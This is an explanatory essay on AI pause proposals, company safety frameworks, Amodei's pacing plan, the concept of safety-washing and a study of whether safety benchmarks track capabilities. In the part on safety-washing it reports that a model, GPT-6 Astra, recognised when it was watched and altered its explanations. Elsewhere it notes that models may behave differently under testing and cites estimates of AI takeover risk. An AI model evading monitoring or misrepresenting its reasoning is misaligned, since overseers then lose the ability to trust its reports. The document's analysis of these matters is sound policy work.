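A safety framework turns gradualism into a company policy. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and decides what test result would show that a model had it or was close. It also decides which safeguards that model would need, which might include filters that block dangerous answers and security that prevents theft of the weights. Development continues while models stay below the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company has to put the safeguards in place before going further, or stop if it can't.

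A framework of this kind contains a conditional pause, so gradualists and supporters of a pause can both approve of it. But they disagree about the burden of proof. The framework lets a company continue until its tests find danger, whereas many supporters of a pause would make the company wait until somebody had shown that continuing was safe.

The policy depends on the tests giving enough warning. Suppose a capability doubles every four months and the company tests for it every six. The capability can grow by a factor of about 2.8 between tests, so the company should set its threshold at roughly a third of the level it considers dangerous. The company needs a bigger margin if its tests underestimate what a model can do, or if the safeguards take months to build. The company also needs safeguards during testing, which is when the July break-ins happened.

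Stopping is hard to reconcile with gradualists' main reason for building. Suppose a company reaches its threshold without adequate safeguards while a less careful rival is a few months behind. If the company joined the race because someone would build the technology anyway, it can give the same reason for not stopping. It also wrote the framework and can revise it, as companies have done.

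## Proposals to pause or stop

People use "pause" for anything from a few weeks' delay at one company to a permanent worldwide ban. Proposals differ in what they would halt, for how long, who has to agree, and what would end the halt. A conditional pause in a company's safety framework binds only that company. Most campaigners want a rule that also binds its rivals, so that a company doesn't fall behind by stopping.

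### What each proposal would halt

In a letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to step in if the laboratories refused. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. PauseAI, a campaign group that started the same year, wants a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general models until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

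The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares want stricter rules. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an international authority should monitor even small collections of advanced AI chips, and that governments should outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI.

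Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

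| Proposal | What it halts | For how long | Who must agree | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All leading laboratories, or governments | Time; the letter sets no test |
| PauseAI, since 2023 | Training of the most powerful general models | Indefinitely | Governments, by treaty | Knowing how to build them safely, under democratic control |
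| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | All progress towards superintelligence, including research on efficiency | Indefinitely | Governments, by treaty | Some way to build it safely, which they consider far off |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Indefinitely | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | – | The US government, as part of an international effort | – |
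| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Nothing outright; it slows the growth of capabilities | No fixed period | Anthropic, then companies in democracies, then other governments | Evidence that a model is safe enough to go further |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence; for a time, all advanced development | Permanently; until regulations exist | The US Congress | Nothing for the ban; federal regulation for the pause |

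A ban on superintelligence could last much longer than a ban on everything beyond GPT-4, though it may sound milder. The 2023 pause could have ended after six months even if nobody had learned anything, but the 2025 ban would continue until somebody produced the evidence to lift it. The 2025 ban is also harder to apply, because nobody can say in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence. A law would have to regulate something measurable, such as chips, computing power or test results. Yudkowsky and Soares choose chips, while the Statement leaves the choice open.

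The employees' letter of July 2026 asks only for the ability to slow down, so someone who wants a ban and an executive who intends to keep training models can both sign it. According to Willison (2026), it had 1,324 signatories by early August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

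1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

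Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. That step is modeled on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. The second step needs governments because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before advancing or deploying it.

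*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had already proposed something similar. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop certain work and notify other developers, who would stop related work too. The developers would resume once they met agreed safety thresholds. Amodei's version emphasizes verification more, since the evaluators would already be inside the companies.

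In November 2026, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a US law. The first three are risk assessments before training, mandatory testing, and embedded evaluators. The fourth would limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. It would bar developers from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after its training, although an agency could extend the wait. The fifth would let the agency block the training or deployment of models that were too capable for their safeguards.

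Anthropic has unilaterally adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI passed beyond human control after six more generations of models, these waits would add 84 days in total. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Both figures are generous, because older models could continue to do research during each wait.

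OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and these limits could rise as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Pachocki admitted laboratories calculate perplexity differently, and points out that OpenAI does not explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

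### The argument for a halt

The argument has four premises:

1. If development continues, companies may soon build AI that people cannot control.
2. Nobody knows how to make such AI safe, or how to tell reliably whether it is.
3. A halt would give people time to find out, or to decide not to build it.
4. Governments could make the halt hold.

Recent evidence has made the first premise more urgent. METR, which Anthropic had allowed to examine its models and safety practices, found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that Paul Christiano then spoke of a material risk of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks many people shortened their forecasts too much in response. Faster research does not show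 how soon AI will become uncontrollable, but the premise requires only a serious chance that this will happen soon.

Gradualists mostly reject the second premise. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. If they are right, Amodei's checkpoints, like safety frameworks, base the decision to continue on tests that may miss the danger. OpenAI concedes part of the point, saying that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

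Some people who oppose a halt now support the third premise. Amodei, for example, calls current models a gold mine for research on alignment. He also stresses the harm a delay would do, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People could still use existing models during a halt, but they would wait longer for anything that only better models could do. How much delay someone should accept therefore depends on how likely they think catastrophe is and how much they expect a halt to reduce the risk.

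The main objections are to the fourth premise, or to halting now rather than later.

### Rival states and verification

Amodei's main objection to stopping is that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), he says American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026), a hostile commentary on a conservative blog, adds that the law he proposes would bind only American companies.

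A lead of that size allows some delay. Suppose Chinese companies do not slow down, and each day of waiting sets American companies back a full day. If they waited 90 days with each generation of models, a six-month lead would last for two generations. If they waited 60 days, a 12-month lead would last for six. The objection is therefore weak against a short American pause but strong against a long one. Once the lead ran out, the United States would need China's agreement or some other way to hold China back.

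Amodei wants to pursue an agreement while tightening controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that this ignores the security dilemma, in which one country sees another's defensive measure as aggression and both end up in an arms race. China's first response fits this pattern. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Hot Air. But China might also reject a deal offered without export controls, because it would then have less reason to worry about falling behind.

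Any agreement also needs a way to detect cheating. Frontier training requires huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors would know where to look. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, and harder still to check whether a company is using AI to improve AI. One expert interviewed for CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

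Amodei suggests four levels of international agreement. Countries could ban high-risk uses such as developing biological weapons, require safety assessments before releases, limit AI's ability to improve itself, and eventually restrict the overall pace of development. NDTV Profit reports that he considers the first two more achievable than a global slowdown. Supporters of a ban on developing advanced AI need an agreement at least as demanding as the fourth level.

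### Better algorithms during a halt

A limit on computing power does not stop people from finding training methods that need less of it. Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10^26 operations, and better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. A model that needs 10^26 operations when the law takes effect would need only 10^25, a tenth of the limit, after about three years and four months.

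Lawmakers could lower the limit over time, but a lower limit covers more people. Hot Air published a complaint that a sample bill from Anthropic defines frontier models by a threshold of 10^25 operations, though the largest models now take about 10^27. Critics fear this would burden small companies. But a low threshold would keep a law effective for longer as training becomes more efficient.

Yudkowsky and Soares address the problem by restricting research as well. This is far more intrusive than counting chips, because someone can have a useful idea in any university or at home. A limit on computing power might still slow research without forbidding it, since researchers could not test which methods work at the largest scale. A halt would then gain some time, but less than the length of the halt itself.

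Amodei's checkpoints are based on what a model can do, regardless of how much computing power went into it. He thinks limits on computing power may be easier to evade than tests of behaviour. But an agency can only test models it knows about, and a capable model may behave differently when it detects a test. Counting chips and testing models therefore work better together.

### Pausing now or later

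Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, has argued that a pause of a given length would be more valuable later, when AI is closer to being dangerous. Researchers would then have more relevant models to study and could use them as assistants, and governments might have clearer evidence of the risk. If the public will tolerate only one pause, using it too early would be a mistake.

It is hard to recognise the right moment to pause. Suppose, for illustration, that a month's pause just before the danger is worth three times as much as a month now, but there is only a one-in-four chance that governments will notice in time and act. Waiting is then worth three-quarters as much as pausing now. With a one-in-two chance, it would be worth one and a half times as much. The employees' letter therefore matters to this argument, because governments that build the tools for a slowdown in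 advance are more likely to manage one when it is most useful.

Shulman's argument for waiting also weakens as AI improves. It was a good reply to a six-month pause in 2023, but anyone who accepts Christiano's estimate of November 2026 should consider whether it is now time to pause.

### The power to enforce a halt

Stopping AI companies requires someone with the authority to do it, and that authority could itself be dangerous. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies to write rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. A worldwide ban would require even more power, including the right for inspectors to enter data centres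 anywhere. If governments exempted their own military laboratories, the ban could leave them with a monopoly on advanced AI.

Continuing the race also concentrates power. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, discusses a plan in which the more careful companies accelerate, get ahead of everyone else and use their lead to improve safety. He argues that this amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering plan to win the race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side try to get powerful AI first. The power to block a training run is narrower, since officials do not acquire a superintelligence by forbidding one, although they could still use that power to favour a particular company.

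Amodei would limit the agency's power to block models by requiring it to follow a defined administrative process. He would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm even when they comply with federal rules. State laws and liability help if the agency is too lax, but they do little to protect a company from an agency that abuses its power. Le Pogam's objection therefore needs a fuller answer, such as quick appeals to independent courts.

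### Whether Amodei is asking for a pause

Amodei is hard to classify because he asks the whole industry to slow down while Anthropic develops new models. The company released one, Claude Fable 5.2, between his two essays. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in November he called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable. But his proposed law would allow a conditional pause, since an agency could halt the training of a model that lacked adequate safeguards, even if the risk was not imminent.

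In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander argued against a strategy known as SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He is a pause advocate with a gradualist's fallback, since he would have the careful companies keep racing only if both options fail. Amodei does not want a general pause even if everyone would agree to it, so he is better described as a gradualist who has decided that development is going too fast.

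Training new models does not by itself show that he is insincere. Axios says the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that they all slow down but fears losing if it slows down alone. Häggström rejects this defence. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do.

A company also has options between racing and stopping for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a frontier developer publicly stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start training again if its rivals do not follow. This would limit what the company lost by going first. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, and that companies seldom act on such evidence. Even so, his proposal weakens the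 claim that a company can do nothing substantial until everyone agrees.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 without waiting for an agreement, shortly before Amodei's first essay. UA.News quotes him accusing both companies of racing towards a self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that Coxon later pledged to donate his equity. Coxon and Amodei both consider the race dangerous, but Coxon stopped contributing to it, while Amodei hopes to change its speed from a leading position. Embedded evaluators would not answer Coxon's accusation if the companies they worked in continued to race.

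Coxon's resignation got people's attention. The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) reports that days later, Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down, possibly alongside other laboratories. Romero credits Coxon with helping to make safety concerns mainstream. How much difference he made is uncertain, because the July break-ins and the employees' letter had already put pressure on the companies.

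Amodei's second and third steps depend on the US government, and President Trump rejected a slowdown soon after the September essay. The White House has accepted some weaker measures that do not limit the pace of development. Amodei credits it with an accord that encourages companies to take steps similar to embedded evaluation, and with a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents.

Some members of Congress want much more. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who called in November for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said Congress could not wait until 2027. Unless Trump changed his mind, supporters of such a law would need two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

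## What counts as safety-washing

Some readers of Amodei's essays saw a serious attempt at restraint, while others saw advertising. Those who suspect advertising often call it safety-washing, but they don't all mean the same thing by the word. It combines two older complaints, that a company's claims are false (greenwashing) and that companies talk about good conduct to avoid regulation (ethics washing).

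### From hotel towels to AI

Seele and Schultz (2022), in *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing*, credit the word greenwashing to the biologist Jay Westerveld, who in 1986 criticised hotels for asking guests to reuse their towels. The hotels said this would conserve water but did not mention that it also reduced their laundry bills. Later terms include humanewashing, which is selling meat or eggs in packaging that suggests kinder farms than the real ones, and AI washing, which is misrepresenting a company's use of AI. According to *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026), in both AI washing and greenwashing, companies know far more than outsiders, who have trouble verifying technical claims.

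Ethics washing became a common charge around 2018. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, complained that ethics was becoming "the new 'industry self-regulation'". He described a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who repeatedly told a conference how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

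A year later, a European Union expert group published ethics guidelines for AI. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, 23 of the group's 52 experts came from companies, and industry representatives successfully pushed to remove "red lines" from the text. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, objected that the guidelines no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reports that he also accused technology firms of funding academic ethics research to stall real regulation.

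It is unclear who first used the term "safety-washing". A commenter on the 2022 LessWrong post *Safetywashing* remembered hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018. Adam Scholl, who wrote the post, replied that he had searched for the word beforehand and found little.

### Three definitions

Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing* for people who "misleadingly portray themselves or their projects as more alignment-friendly than they are". *Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as "misleading people into thinking that some products or practices are 'safe'", or that a company gives safety a high priority when it does not. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in a paper also titled *Safetywashing*, apply the word to cases where "capability improvements are misrepresented as safety advancements". Their paper is about benchmarks, the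 standard tests researchers use to compare models.

The definitions set different standards. Suppose researchers find a training method that reduces a model's harmful answers by a third and improves its coding just as much, then publish it as safety research and describe both effects accurately. Scholl could hardly object, since they have not portrayed the method as better than it is. Ren and colleagues could object under their standard of differential progress, which reserves the label "safety research" for work that improves safety more than capabilities.

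Only *Beware safety-washing* explicitly covers a company's priorities. A company can describe every product truthfully and still exaggerate how much safety affects its decisions, for example by publicizing a safety team but giving it little power.

In practice, people use the word for five different things.

### False claims about a product

In October 2026, eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Neely (2026) writes in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that they accuse the company of deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. The claims are untested. In Neely's account, the case concerns what OpenAI said about the model and does not rely on showing that the model is dangerous. This kind of safety-washing charge is the closest to ordinary greenwashing, and it is the easiest to settle because a court can compare a statement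 with the product.

### Capability research labelled as safety

Scholl's example was a start-up that planned to train a model to use every API in the world. (An API lets one program operate another.) The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the argument, the work would help alignment because it involved collecting feedback about people's preferences. He guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but said he had read only the company's website and might be missing something.

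Ren and colleagues describe three ways in which capability work can come to be labelled as safety research. In "safety by association", people assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes is safety research. To look responsible, companies under public pressure may report safety scores that rise with general capability. Researchers who want a grant have a reason to describe capability work in the funder's terms. Their main finding, that many safety scores rise as models become more capable, shows that capability gains could often be mislabelled as safety progress, but not how often anyone does this deliberately.

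A gain in capabilities does not prove that the label "safety research" is false. Calling RLHF safety research, for example, may accurately describe part of its effect.

### A narrow topic in place of a larger one

*Beware safety-washing* warns that companies may say "safety" when they mean AI that is unbiased and not hateful. The technology industry usually calls content moderation and abuse prevention "trust and safety", and the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 used the same phrase. The declaration praised the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul for their work on safety, but its own paragraph on the subject promised only to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. A reader could mistake this much narrower promise for a continuation of the earlier summits' work on catastrophic risk.

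A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* objected that making today's AI unbiased is relevant to making future AI harmless. The author agreed, but distinguished three kinds of people who work on problems such as sexist output. Some hope to learn how to control more dangerous systems, some care about sexism for its own sake, and some find catastrophic risk too hard and choose an easier problem that they can also call safety. The commenter added a fourth kind, who has studied the arguments for existential risk, finds them flimsy, and makes AI safer by working on faulty medical diagnosis or weapon systems instead.

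The commenter is right about that researcher. A narrow topic becomes safety-washing only when the audience has reason to think it covers the larger one. A more specific term, such as "existential safety", would prevent much of the confusion.

### Summits that lend legitimacy

Shortly after the Bletchley summit of November 2023, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argued that world leaders had lent their legitimacy to an agenda that increasingly looked like safety-washing. His article, AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), makes the familiar complaint that speculative risks distract from documented harms. It also makes a less familiar one from engineering:

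- Software becomes unsafe when it is so complex that nobody can say what it should and should not do, and so nobody can vouch for it.
- Frontier models are like this by design, because developers mean them to be used for almost anything. A "safe frontier model" is therefore an oxymoron.
- Training a model to give more acceptable answers makes it more reliable, but reliable software is not necessarily safe. Harm comes from how people and other systems use it.
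- Certifying models would therefore not make them safe, and would help companies to keep them secret.

Dobbe compares AI certification to the case of the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive ordered staff to retest contaminated peanuts until a test came back negative. Nine people died of salmonella poisoning. The case is a good argument against letting a company choose which results count, but a weaker one against certification by inspectors who take their own samples.

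The July 2026 break-ins support part of Dobbe's case, because the damage depended on what the agents could reach as well as on the models. But they count against his claim that the inherent risks of complex models have nothing to do with capabilities, because less capable agents could not have broken in.

Critics of the Paris summit had the opposite complaint, that it neglected safety. France had dropped "safety" from the summit's name and made it one of five topics. The lead organiser, Anne Bouverot, called the earlier concern with catastrophic risk "a bit of a science fiction moment", and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. Some safety advocates called it safety-washing, but except for the declaration's wording, the term fits poorly, because the organisers and Vance said openly that they had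 other priorities. A summit that plainly neglects safety also gives companies less cover than one whose organisers claim to provide it.

Critics have accused both the Bletchley and Paris AI summits of safety-washing. Dobbe, who judges a summit by how it deals with the harm AI is already doing, accused Bletchley of taking catastrophe too seriously. The critics of Paris said that summit didn't take catastrophe seriously enough, because they judge a summit by how it deals with catastrophes that governments might prevent.

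### Sincere work that makes building acceptable

The broadest use of the term covers honest work that has a bad effect. In March 2026 an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI published *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, criticising outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. The adviser argues that they test models for dangerous capabilities while no rule stops a company from releasing a dangerous model, and that by testing model by model they accept that companies may continue until somebody finds a danger. The adviser does not accuse them of faking results. The evaluators depend on the companies for access, and the companies gain a reputation for welcoming scrutiny. METR's chief executive had said in an interview that its early work, done under confidentiality agreements, was not meaningful oversight.

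One reply listed existing laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and said evaluators had helped to get such laws passed. That corrects an overstatement, but the post's complaint was about rules that require independent audits and make companies act on bad results, and the reply did not show that these laws do both. Another commenter made a stronger point, that legislators can regulate more easily when people who know how to test models are already at work.

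The first reply compared the burden of proof for AI with that for medicines. American companies could once sell whatever drugs they liked. In 1962, after a disaster and decades of weaker rules, the government made them prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it. The reply argued that evaluators are preparing for a similar change in AI, where developers would have to prove that their systems are safe. The comparison is encouraging only if people can recover from the AI equivalent of that disaster.

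Even if evaluators help companies keep building, calling their work safety-washing is misleading. The AI Security Institute, for example, states that its evaluations are not comprehensive and are not intended to designate any system as safe. If a company advertised those tests as proof of safety, the company would be safety-washing, not the institute. The objection to the evaluators is about strategy, as is Ngo's similar objection to much alignment research.

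### Whether intent is required

Research on greenwashing usually treats it as deliberate, according to Seele and Schultz. They also define machinewashing, their word for misleading behaviour about ethical AI, as a strategy. Scholl is less strict, and thinks that the clearest cases of greenwashing involve deception but that some hotel managers who put up signs about towels sincerely care about the environment. Ren and colleagues' "safety by association" requires only that an audience trust a famous name, so it can happen without deception.

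People can also mislead themselves. A policy trainee who had left a well-paid job to work on AI in the European Parliament later concluded that they had been trying to do something that looked like contributing to AI safety, with only a tenuous idea of how it would help. Many colleagues seemed to be making the same mistake.

In a forum exchange about safety research inside AI companies, one participant described safety-washing as research that an employer's commercial interests and reputation have substantially skewed, so that its mistakes tend to favour the employer. The researchers may not notice, because people are good at rationalising. A second participant suggested calling accidental cases "safetywishing", a gentler term. A third replied that people dislike the blame more than the word, and that they can deserve blame even in accidental cases. On this view, someone whose safety research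 gives a tobacco company cover is responsible for that, even if they have sincerely talked themselves into it.

The tobacco comparison shows that people can be culpable without meaning harm, for example through negligence. It doesn't show that safety research at AI companies is cover, because that depends on what the research achieves. Suppose a researcher develops a cigarette filter that cuts each smoker's risk of death by 20 per cent, and the company advertises it truthfully. If the advertisement increases the number of smokers by 50 per cent, deaths rise by 20 per cent, even though nobody intended this.

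Intent is therefore a poor criterion for identifying safety-washing. Outsiders can seldom establish it, and a false impression does the same damage whether or not anyone intended it: it can reassure the public, attract staff who would otherwise stay away, and leave a company with less reason to do real safety work. Intent matters more in deciding how to respond. A sincere researcher may change their approach when somebody points out the problem, as the participant who suggested "safetywishing" argued, whereas a regulator will have to deal with someone who is lying. The California statute's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reflects the same distinction.

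A financial interest does not prove bad faith. In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says he thinks many of the AI companies' views about safety are "very genuinely held", but he also points out that cheaper rivals threaten their business.

### Whether anyone can refute the charge

The commenter who defended work on bias also worried that the charge could become a "bludgeon" against anyone whose approach the accuser dislikes. People can measure a company's carbon emissions or inspect its farms, the commenter argued, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The *Beware safety-washing* author agreed that this could happen but doubted that the right approach to climate or animal welfare was so obvious either.

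A company accused of safety-washing can be left with no way to answer the charge. If it publishes safety research, critics call the research public relations, and if it stops, they say it never cared. Some definitions make this worse. Seele and Schultz quote a definition in which greenwashing consists partly of an outsider's accusation that a company's green message is misleading. That may describe how a scandal develops, but under this definition the company cannot show that the accusation is wrong.

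The charge can be refuted only if the accuser says what the work needed to achieve. Suppose a filter blocks 90 per cent of attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model, and its predecessor blocked 50 per cent. The new filter is clearly better at stopping casual users. But if each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of succeeding, a persistent user who tries 20 times has about an 88 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Whether the company is safety-washing depends on whether it claimed to stop persistent users or only casual ones.

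*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) uses public evidence to score companies against a stated baseline, the promises they made to the US government. Scale AI earned a point for safety research because it had produced a test of models' knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It earned none for reporting safety evaluations because the researchers found none for its own product, Donovan. Scale could contest that score by publishing such evaluations. However, the method can't detect work that a company keeps private, and keeping a promise may not make anyone safer.

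Researchers can also state a baseline for themselves. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the benchmark paper, responded to Scholl's post by recommending "X-Risk Sheets", questionnaires in which researchers explain how a paper reduces existential risk. A critic expected people to fill them in as a formality, and thought researchers could make a far-fetched case for the benefit of almost any AI paper. One of Hendrycks's colleagues replied that researchers already make such claims to funders in conversation, and that critics can at least challenge a specific written claim. Both are probably right, so the sheets are useful only if someone reads them critically.

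### A test in four questions

1. What exactly does the company or researcher claim? "Safe" is too vague to test, while "refuses more requests for weapons instructions than last year's model" is not.
2. What is the baseline? It might be an earlier model, the progress that greater capability would have brought anyway, or the level needed to prevent a catastrophe.
3. Who checks the claim, and can they publish what they find?
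4. What does the claim cost the person or company making it?

A safety commitment needs a fixed baseline. Wagner's proposed criteria for serious ethics commitments include a stable list of standards. The evaluators behind a 2026 safety index accused four leading companies of "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

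Outside checks vary in strength. Neely reports that Anthropic has given six METR staff access to company hardware, offices and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into each category. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test models before release. The companies would have helped to design the body that checks them, so its independence would depend on who appointed and paid its staff.

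Spending a lot on a measure is evidence that a company is sincere, because a company that cares only about appearances will prefer cheap gestures. Scholl's example is the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on advertisements featuring it. But the amount spent is poor evidence of whether a measure works. Scholl guesses that the hotels' signs did the environment a little good, even though the hotels saved money on laundry.

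The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI was safety-washing when it claimed that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its best-aligned system yet. Tom's Hardware reports that misaligned outcomes on one test of computer use fell from 18.8 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 3.4 per cent for Astra. OpenAI ran the test itself. It also admitted, against its own interest, that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor and that the model had begun to recognise when it was being watched and to alter its explanations. The admission is evidence that OpenAI was sincere, but it also makes the 3.4 per cent figure less reassuring, since Astra may have recognised that test too.

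## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

When a company says its new model is safer than the last, it usually cites a score on a safety benchmark. But the new model is normally more capable too, and it may score better simply because it knows more or reasons better. In a study published at NeurIPS in 2024, Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked models' general capabilities.

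### How the study worked

The main analysis covered 26 chat models, which are base models that developers have trained further to hold conversations. All had publicly available weights. The researchers took three steps:

1. They collected each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled them so that every benchmark had the same average and spread.
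2. They used principal component analysis to turn the 12 results into one capabilities score. This method gives each benchmark a weight, chosen so that the weighted total spreads the models out as widely as possible. That total is called the first principal component.
3. They scored the same models on safety benchmarks, reversed any scale on which a lower number was safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and each safety score.

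A single capabilities score loses little information if models that are good at one subject are usually good at the others. Here the score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variance between the chat models' results.

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. It is 100 per cent if they put the models in the same order, −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other, and around zero if neither helps predict the other. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, the correlation is 90 per cent. The sizes of the gaps between models don't affect it.

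| Safety benchmark | What the model has to do | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Give good answers in a conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Give answers that users prefer to a rival's | 62.1% |
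| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoid stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoid stereotypes when a text leaves the answer open | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoid harming others in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

To interpret these figures, Ren and colleagues note that pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent, and they call anything below 40 per cent low. Using the 67.5 per cent figure slightly favours their argument, because it comes from comparing single benchmarks, whereas the table compares each benchmark with a combined score that smooths out much of the noise. The 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 83 per cent with the combined score, though this is somewhat inflated because each of them is part of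 that score. By this stricter standard, QuALITY, ETHICS and TruthfulQA still look like capability benchmarks, but Chatbot Arena is a doubtful case.

The benchmarks near the top mostly test what a model knows or understands, while MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy test what it tends to do. A person can pass an ethics exam and still behave badly, and so may a model. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring, because plausible arguments about which safety properties are separate from capabilities have often been wrong.

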